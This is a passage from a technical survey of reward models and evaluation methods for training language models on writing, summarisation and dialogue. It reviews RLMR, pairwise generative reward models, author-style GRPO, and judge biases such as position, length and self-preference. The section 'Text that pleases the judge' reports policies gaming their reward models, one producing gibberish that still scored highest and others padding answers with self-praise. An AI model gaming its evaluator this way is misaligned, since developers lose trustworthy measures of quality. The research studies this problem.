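Adding quality and compliance scores with fixed weights instead can reinforce a failing completion when most of its group fails. Suppose completions with rewards of 9, 3 and 2 fail the compliance check and one with a reward of 5 passes. If quality is rescaled to between 0 and 1 and given the same weight as the check, the four score 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75. The first is above the average of 0.36, so training makes it more likely even though it failed the check. RLMR's penalty for this group is 21, which puts all three failures below the average.

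However, the rule guarantees only the sign of the advantage. Such a large penalty spreads the rewards out, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is 9.6 here, so the best-written failure gets an advantage of only −0.10. If every completion fails, the formula divides by zero, so the method drops the group. It also drops groups whose rewards are all very high or all very low.

Liao and colleagues trained four models on 8,739 prompts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 32B. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the responses on WritingBench. WriteEval is the team's own set of 890 Chinese requests, on which a judge model compares each completion with the answer experts preferred from six strong models. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify.

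| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Quality reward only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Requirements check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Both, with fixed equal weights | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR, keeping all groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Training with either reward alone worsened what the other measured, while RLMR improved both. But RLMR loses about three quarters of its WritingBench lead over fixed weights when it keeps the uninformative groups, so the penalty rule probably accounts for less of the gain than the paper suggests. The rule's effect is clearer on IFEval, where the lead remains even with those groups included.

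People also compared the policies on 200 WriteEval requests. They preferred RLMR to the quality-only policy in 45.5% of comparisons and to the fixed-weight policy in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses for RLMR. The paper's abstract gives an expert win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

In one test request, a doctor was answering a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply had to begin and end with specified sentences. The quality-only policy wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The fixed-weight policy included both sentences, with stock phrases between them. RLMR's letter included both sentences and was more personal, but it had labels such as "Greeting" above its parts.

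### Comparing stories with one another

An ordinary reward model scores each story by itself, whereas a pairwise generative reward model takes two stories together, generates an analysis and then selects the better one. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from two teams at Alibaba, used such reward models to train language models to write.

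Jia and colleagues built their reward model from Qwen3 32B. They first trained it on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which reached the correct verdict whichever text came first. They then trained it with GRPO on about 10,000 preference pairs, with a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower. Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 32B and more than 4,000 story pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reasoning for some of these pairs, and added pairs on which several strong models agreed.

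Both teams then trained the policy in much the same way:

1. The policy writes a group of completions to one prompt.
2. The software picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The reward model compares each of the others with the reference.
4. A completion gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it loses.

Suppose there are five stories, ranked from A (best) to E (worst), and the reward model always ranks them correctly. Their rewards depend on which story becomes the reference. The reference gets a reward of 0 here, as in *Rewarding Creativity*.

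| Reference | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

On average, each story's reward reflects its rank, although the reward model makes only four comparisons per group instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. But the rewards from a single random choice of reference can be misleading. If the best story is the reference, the second-best gets the same −1 as the worst.

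Jia and colleagues use the +1 and −1 directly as advantages, and drop a group if its average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. In the example, this removes the groups with A or E as the reference. Li and colleagues instead keep these groups and let GRPO subtract the group's mean. With A as the reference, the mean is −0.8, so A gets an advantage of 0.8 and the others get −0.2 each, and training still favours the best story.

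Neither version accounts for how much better one story is than the other, so a nearly random judgment between two almost equal stories still produces a full-sized update.

Li and colleagues also weight the rewards by the entropy of the policy's token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. They multiply a winning story's reward by 1.5 if entropy was high and by 0.5 if it was low. They multiply a losing story's reward by 1.5 if entropy was low and leave it unchanged if it was high. In 58.9% of comparisons, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with equal weights.

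Jia and colleagues trained one policy, Writing-Zero, directly from the pretrained Qwen3 32B, and another, Writing-R1, from a model that had been through SFT. Their data were mainly Chinese. Li and colleagues started from a 72B Qwen model with extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens of story-related text. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 passages from published novels, for which other models had reconstructed the outlines and character profiles.

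The table shows human comparisons on 166 prompts for Writing-R1 and 300 for the policy in *Rewarding Creativity*.

| Policy | Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | Its SFT model | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Writing-R1 | GRPO with an ordinary reward model | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Its SFT model | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | GRPO with an ordinary reward model | 67% | 12% | 21% |
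| *Rewarding Creativity* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 16% | 25% |

Both policies clearly improved on their SFT models. Writing-R1 won 28 comparisons and lost 18 against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of these comparisons change the reward model and the training method together. Li and colleagues also ran their full method with an ordinary reward model, and people preferred the version with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. This is the best evidence that the reward model itself matters. But the ordinary reward model was a weak baseline. It matched the screenwriters on only 54.1% of 500 test pairs, compared with 68.3% for the generative model and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet without special training.

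Ordinary reward models did much better in *LitBench*, which trained them on over 43,000 pairs of stories. Reasoning may therefore help most when expert labels are scarce.

### Writing the criteria first

The reward model in *UniCreative* first lists the criteria that matter for the request. For a scary story, it might list atmosphere and a plot twist, and for a greeting card, warmth and brevity. It then compares two completions on those criteria, much as a judge model applies a rubric.

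Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B for this on LitBench's training pairs and 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings. The fine-tuned model chose the more popular story in 80.7% of LitBench's test pairs, compared with 78% for the best ordinary reward model in *LitBench*. The two reward models started from different language models, and Wei and colleagues compare theirs mainly with untrained versions, so it is unclear how much the criteria contributed to the higher score.

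The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on groups of six completions, without SFT or example answers. Each completion faces a random opponent from its own group, and the reward has three parts:

- 2 for a win or −2 for a loss, judged without the outline, if there is one;
- −5 if a long piece has no outline or a short piece has one;
- a deduction of up to 5 if a long piece is too short or a short piece too long.

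A long story that wins its comparison but has no outline gets 2 − 5 = −3, below the −2 for a losing story with an outline, so the structural rule outweighs quality. The paper calls the policy's ability to decide when to plan "emergent", but the reward trains it directly. On 400 test requests, the 8B policy chose the right mode 91.4% of the time, up from 74.5% before training, while the 1.7B policy's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

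WritingBench scores, out of 100, rose from 63.1 to 73.7 for the smallest policy, from 71.4 to 77.4 for the 4B policy and from 77.1 to 82.4 for the largest. The share of the 8B policy's greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. These gains warrant some caution because the main results include no human comparison of the policies' writing. The team also produced some training prompts with WritingBench's own method, so those prompts probably resembled the test requests.

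### Imitating an author

Imitating an author's style gives the policy a more definite target. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to write like Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy, with a separate policy for each author.

Their style judge is a text-embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. They trained it on 100,000 pairs of passages from 978 books by 489 authors, so that passages by the same author scored higher than passages by different authors. To discourage it from relying on subject matter, they compared only books from the same category, such as adventure stories.

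The 8B model first learned to write complete stories from examples generated by a 120B open model. GRPO then trained each policy on 40 plots, with 10 more held back for testing. The reward was

r = 0.6 · style + 0.3 · content + 0.1 · completeness

The style score is the story's similarity to a passage from the target book. A separate judge model rates the content, and a program checks the length and whether the last line contains "THE END". A story that scores 0.8 for style, 0.6 for content and 1 on the program's checks would get an overall score of 0.76.

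| Author | Trained 8B model | 120B open model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Mark Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 |

On this scale, 1 is a similarity that only a quarter of pairs of passages by the same author exceed. An average of 0.98 therefore means that almost every imitation was closer to its Austen passage than most same-author pairs are to each other. The policy may have learned to imitate Austen very well, or it may have learned to exploit the judge, which supplied both the reward and the final score. The tests used no human readers. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may still respond to vocabulary and meaning as well as style.

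### Text that pleases the judge

The clearest failure occurred when Jia and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen3 32B with GRPO and an ordinary reward model. Some of its answers turned into gibberish, but the model still received the highest WritingBench score in their tests.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen3 32B | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| The same, with an ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
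| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| SFT model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| The same, with an ordinary reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The in-house test has 211 requests, and its scores come from a reward model trained on human judgements of answers to those requests. The gibberish-prone policy scored well below Writing-Zero on this test. WritingBench's critic has an average agreement of 83% with people, but it can evidently still misjudge text that a policy has optimised against another reward model.

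Most text that pleases the judge is harder to spot. The same policy often ended its answers by explaining how well they met the request. These explanations made up 22% of its text, compared with 10% for the SFT model and 4% for Writing-Zero. Writing-Zero used a pairwise judge with reasoning and produced much less of this padding, but its training algorithm also differed, so the judge may not account for the whole difference.

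The ordinary reward model was also more accurate, choosing the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs on a creative-writing test, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise model. Again, the reward model that was more accurate on existing text did not train the better policy. Requiring a completion to win two separate comparisons to earn +1 barely changed the in-house score, which rose from 3.84 to 3.86.

Checking whether answers meet the user's requirements also helps limit length. When Liao and colleagues trained on quality alone, the average answer grew to more than 1,400 tokens. With RLMR's penalty, length stayed under control while the quality reward continued to rise. Correcting the reward model's training data for length can also reduce the problem. Fein and colleagues found that reward models trained without this correction strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs and reached only 70%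 accuracy on the corrected test.

A judge can also shape a model's writing without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues used a judge model to select 12,000 training texts and fine-tuned a 7B model on them. The fine-tuned model scored 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 7.43 for the standard version and 8.15 for the much stronger o1-Preview. Some of this gain may reflect the judge's biases, since the same kind of judge selected the texts and scored the result.

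### Loss of variety

A policy trained on preferences can also write good stories that are all alike. This can follow from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model opens a ghost story in ten ways, equally often, and readers prefer one of these to any other 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of about 0.5. At β = 0.1, the favoured opening gets e^5 ≈ 148 times the weight of each alternative, so the optimal policy uses it 94% of the time. Compared with any one alternative, 38% of readers would prefer the alternative, but the policy would rarely write it.

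At β = 0.5, the same opening would appear only 23% of the time. But Wei and colleagues used β = 0.001 and Liu and colleagues used 0.0005, values too small to constrain the policy much. Liu and colleagues warn that their small set of plots can encourage repeated structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings.

Good writing seems to take more forms than mediocre writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, the standard deviation of length was three times as large for the preferred English pieces as for the rejected ones. Length is a crude measure of variety, but a policy that converges on one successful pattern would lose even the variation in length.

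The five training papers report scores and win rates, but not how varied the stories were before and after training. Liu and colleagues chose GRPO partly because they expected it to allow more variety than DPO, but they did not test this. The confidence weights in *Rewarding Creativity* come closest to protecting variety, because a winning story receives three times as much reward if the policy's confidence was low while writing it. This should slow the policy's drift towards a few safe patterns. The 58.9% win rate shows that readers liked the results, but comparing two stories at a time cannot reveal whether many others begin the same way.

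## How results are measured in summarisation, dialogue and writing

Researchers mostly judge preference training by five measures: the reward model's score on new prompts, people's choices between two texts, ratings of separate qualities, a judge model's choices, and Elo scores. A policy that ranks above another on one measure can rank below it on a different one.

### What each measure can show

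The easiest measure to collect is the average reward on held-out prompts, which were not used in training. It shows whether the algorithm is maximising its objective and whether the gain carries over to new prompts. It can't show that the text is better, and using it as the final test would be circular, because training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong, and the reward model makes the same kinds of mistake on new prompts.

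People's choices avoid this circularity, but they are noisy, and noise pulls a win rate towards 50%. Suppose a new policy writes the better text for 80% of prompts, and each person picks the better text 75% of the time. The policy then wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of comparisons. A more consistent judge would give the same policy a higher win rate, so win rates from different judges aren't comparable. Win rates also depend on which texts the policy is compared with, since summaries written by Reddit users are easier to beat than a professional's.

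Some researchers instead ask for ratings of separate qualities. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries written by humans and by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The human-written summaries averaged 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude were 0.13 to 0.25 points ahead on coherence. Asking people only which summary was better would not have shown this trade-off.

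Elo scores turn many pairwise results into one number per model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B) / 400))

Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, where one unit of reward equals 400 / log 10, or about 174 points. A gap of 100 points means a 64% win rate. Elo can rank models that were never compared directly, but a single rating can't show that a model wins on stories and loses on code. The same gain in win rate also adds more points at the extremes. Going from 50% to 52% adds 14 points, and going from 89% to 91% adds 39.

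### The margin of error of a win rate

If a policy wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a win rate of 60% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.24 / 1,000) = 0.0155, so the margin is 3.0 points and the true rate probably lies between 57% and 63%. In Elo terms, that is anywhere from 49 to 92 points. Getting the margin down to 1 point takes about 9,200 prompts, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

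Comparing two policies is harder, since both win rates contain error. If both policies are compared with the same opponent, but on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.3 points. A policy with a 63% win rate may then be no better than one with a 60% win rate. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces the margin, because some prompts are easy for both policies. If their results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 3.0 points.

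When a tie counts as half a win, ties reduce the margin of error for a given score because the results vary less. A policy that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 20% scores 60%, with a margin of error of 2.3 points on 1,000 prompts.

Many published gaps between algorithms are between 1 and 4 points, which is close to the noise level. The formula also leaves out an important source of variation, the random seed used in training. Training the same algorithm with a different seed gives a different policy, and testing one policy on more prompts does not measure how much policies vary between seeds.

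### PPO and ReMax under two judges

Which algorithm ranks first can depend on the judge. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a form of REINFORCE. ReMax's baseline is the reward for the completion the policy produces by always picking the most probable token. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won against its supervised model, as judged by an open reward model and by GPT-4. The reward model was a DeBERTa model for the Reddit summaries and a 7B model called Beaver for dialogue.

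| Task and starting model | Reward model: PPO | Reward model: ReMax | GPT-4: PPO | GPT-4: ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 65.8 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 63.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.3 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 66.9 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 69.8 | 71.4 | 67.5 | 66.8 |

The two judges, DeBERTa and GPT-4, favour different algorithms in every row. For summaries, DeBERTa's scores put PPO 3.1 points ahead of ReMax on Pythia and 6.0 points behind it on Llama, while GPT-4's scores put ReMax ahead on Pythia and PPO ahead on Llama.

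In GPT-4's evaluation, the gaps between PPO and ReMax are only 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the tables have no error bars. At win rates near 70%, reducing the margin of error on a difference to 1 point would take about 16,000 prompts per policy. GPT-4's judgments are therefore best read as showing no clear difference between the two methods. A paper that reported only DeBERTa's evaluation of Llama would have appeared to show a convincing win for ReMax.

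The comparison was a by-product of testing a method that traces bad answers to misleading training comparisons, removes their influence from the reward model and trains the policy further. For summaries, the researchers used DeBERTa both to identify bad answers and to score the result. The method raised win rates across the four summarisation policies by an average of 10.8 points when scored by DeBERTa and 8.1 points when scored by GPT-4. Most of the improvement therefore remains under a different judge, but the circular measure gives the larger figure. DeBERTa had also been trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the dataset used for the policies' own reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

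### Position bias

Judge models often favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, showing every pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, so swapping the summaries reversed the result. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the pair and the second if it came after.

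Position bias varies widely between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that experts had compared. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. It was off by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. The last two almost always repeated their own verdicts when given the same comparison again, so repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal the bias.

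Position bias matters most when two texts are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that when judges compared texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were for students, position bias occurred mostly on pairs close together in the ranking. Two policies trained from the same model will often produce texts of similar quality.

The standard correction for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the first text in 30% of pairs regardless of content, and prefers the new policy's text in 70% of the rest. The new policy then wins 49% + 30% = 79% of comparisons if its text always comes first, and 49% if it always comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 64%. Counting only the pairs with the same verdict in both orders gives 70%, which is higher because it excludes the pairs decided by position. If those pairs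 really are ties, 64% is the fairer summary.

Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion before choosing. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The researchers acknowledge that this measures only consistency. A judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent but would give no information about which output is better.

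### Length bias and AlpacaEval's correction

In the same experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers then set each summary's target length at 10% of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent the summary back for revision until it was within a tenth of the target. After that, the longer summary won only 57% of the time. Some of the longer summaries that won before this change may have been better than the shorter ones.

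When the texts already exist, a statistical correction is easier. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge estimates the probability that a model's answer is better than a fixed baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate the win rate at equal lengths with a logistic regression, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. This one predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

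P(model wins) = σ( a + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + c · γ_x )

Here a is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, ΔL is its answer's extra length and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The term γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and c is how strongly difficulty affects this model. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional paragraph counts for less. The calculation goes as follows:

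1. The judge compares the model with the baseline on every instruction.
2. A joint regression over all models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulty of each instruction.
3. With those difficulties fixed, a separate regression for the new model estimates a, φ and c.
4. The length term becomes zero for every instruction, and the formula gives a new probability of winning.
5. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

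Suppose a = −0.4, φ = 1, the difficulty term is zero, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) = 0.76, the predicted win rate is σ(0.36) = 59%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the model is favoured only because its answer is longer.

Without a correction for response length, one version of GPT-4 scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With the correction, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

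The length correction created a new weakness, because a developer could deliberately cut off the answers a model was likely to lose with, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ. A deeper problem is that the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a policy's answers are better because they explain more, the correction removes part of a real improvement.

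Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' summaries before length control. Newer judges and a different task may explain some of the difference. Still, the correlation is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge would show one if better answers tended to be longer. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions for the judges, so their result isn't a good reason to stop controlling for length.

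### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of models from the same family. This bias is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers are often better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that a raw difference in scores can reflect both bias and real quality.

A weak judge can also look biased towards its own answers when it is only uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using stand-ins of similar ability as a baseline for each judge. On the MATH500 mathematics test, the correction removed 98.8% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, significant self-preference remained for 7 of 11 models. Uncorrected figures may therefore exaggerate self-preference and attribute it to the wrong models.

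The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used all five of their models as judges and excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. The judges ranked the human-written summaries above each model's in 70% to 95% of cases, slightly more often than people did (66% to 90%).

### How often judges agree with people

How closely a judge model agrees with human raters depends on the task and on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. A 32B judge model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

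Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the other crowdworkers' ratings, so they weren't answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it, so they were of little use for ranking systems. The experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more.

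A judge's instructions also affect its agreement with experts. On a sample of the same summaries, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's α between two LLM judges and experts of 0.48 to 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. The judges' instructions required text without formatting problems, and every SummEval summary is in lower case. Krippendorff's α reflects differences in the level of the scores as well as their order, so a judge that marked every summary down for missing capitals would get a low α even if it ranked the summaries sensibly.

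For dialogue, Norman and colleagues' judges matched the experts' choices on MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time. To correct for lucky agreement, they also calculated Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. The paper reports a κ of only 0.38 to 0.51 and attributes the gap between percentage agreement and κ to chance, but chance can't account for all of it. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them, so the judges probably also had trouble recognising ties.

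LLM judges agree with people much less often on creative writing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a sample of the expert preferences from *Beyond Correctness*. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini matched 51% of the preferences, GPT-5.2 53% and Qwen3 32B 64%, where guessing would match 50%. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57% and made little difference to the other two.

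Judges can also overrate machine-written prose. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models, without revealing who had written which. For creativity, people gave the human-written stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 and the machine-written ones 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge model gave them 4.90 and 5.00. Every machine-written story got full marks, so the judge could not have ranked two writing policies on this scale. Even among the human-written stories, its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for how detailed the story was.

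### Checking whether a summary is faithful

A summary can read well and still contain claims its source does not support. The simplest test is to ask, for each summary, whether the source supports it. *Thomson* (2026) describes two human-labelled datasets for this yes-or-no question. CoGenSumm has 400 items based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. XSumFaith has 1,250 items based on much freer one-sentence summaries, where words shared with the source are a weaker sign that it supports the summary.

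Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, is the better score for these tests. If 90% of summaries are faithful, a judge that calls every summary faithful is 90% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Using this measure, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges' agreement with people varied greatly from one dataset to another. Llama 3.1's accuracy also changed noticeably between identical runs.

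Newer methods check one claim at a time. A language model splits the summary into short claims and decides whether the source supports each one. The score is usually the share of claims judged to be supported. "Ana, a nurse, moved to Leeds in May" contains three claims: Ana is a nurse, she moved to Leeds, and she moved in May. If the month in the source is June, the score is 2/3. *TrueBrief* (2026) uses a method of this kind and finds that longer summaries tend to be less faithful. Preference training that lengthens summaries could therefore raise win rates while lowering faithfulness.

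The result also depends on which sources can support a claim. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked claims against outside sources with four automatic methods, and human-written summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. When claims were checked against only the source document, the human-written summaries scored below the models' average on the science news dataset, one of five. Writers for a general audience often add true background, which a source-only check counts as invented.

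Checking a summary against outside sources is fairer to human writers who add true information from outside the document, but it measures whether the summary is true rather than whether it sticks to the document. It accepts a summary that adds true information against instructions, and it can penalise one that accurately reports a mistake in the source. Checking against the source alone is better for a developer who wants a policy to stick to a document, even though it may be harsh on human writers.

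### Public arenas and style control

Dialogue has a much larger source of human judgement. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where a user types any question, gets answers from two models and votes for one before the site reveals the models' names. The prompts are fresh and come from real users, but voters may not check facts, and a neat layout can influence them.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described a correction for style in 2024. The ordinary ranking is a Bradley–Terry regression with one strength per model. They added four features of style, namely length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists:

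P(A wins) = σ( strength_A − strength_B + Σ_k g_k · z_k )

where g_k is the effect of feature k on voters and z_k is the normalised difference between the two answers. For length,

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

This scale divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also adjusts for loading time.

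Style control has the same limitation as AlpacaEval's correction. Longer answers may contain better reasoning, and the votes alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest randomised trials to separate them.

It also doesn't correct for how developers use the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing, after which some developers published only selected scores, and unequal access to the arena's data. Selection alone can raise a score. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The company behind the arena, now called Arena, also sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the developers it ranks. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reported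 in June that these evaluations had annualised revenue of about $100 million.

### Measures, biases and corrections by task

| Task | Measure | Main bias | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Reward on held-out prompts | The policy exploits the reward model's errors | Use people or an independent judge for the final test |
| Summaries: overall quality | Win rate against a reference summary | Length and position | Set a length budget and show each pair in both orders |
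| Summaries: faithfulness | Share of claims the source supports | Penalises true background information | Check unsupported claims against outside sources, if the task allows additions |
| Dialogue: benchmark | Judge model's win rate | Length and self-preference | Length-controlled win rate and a judge from another family |
| Dialogue: public arena | Elo score from users' votes | Style and selective reporting | Style control and publication of every tested version |
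| Creative writing | Judge model's score or win rate | Overrates machine-written prose | Blind comparisons by experienced readers |
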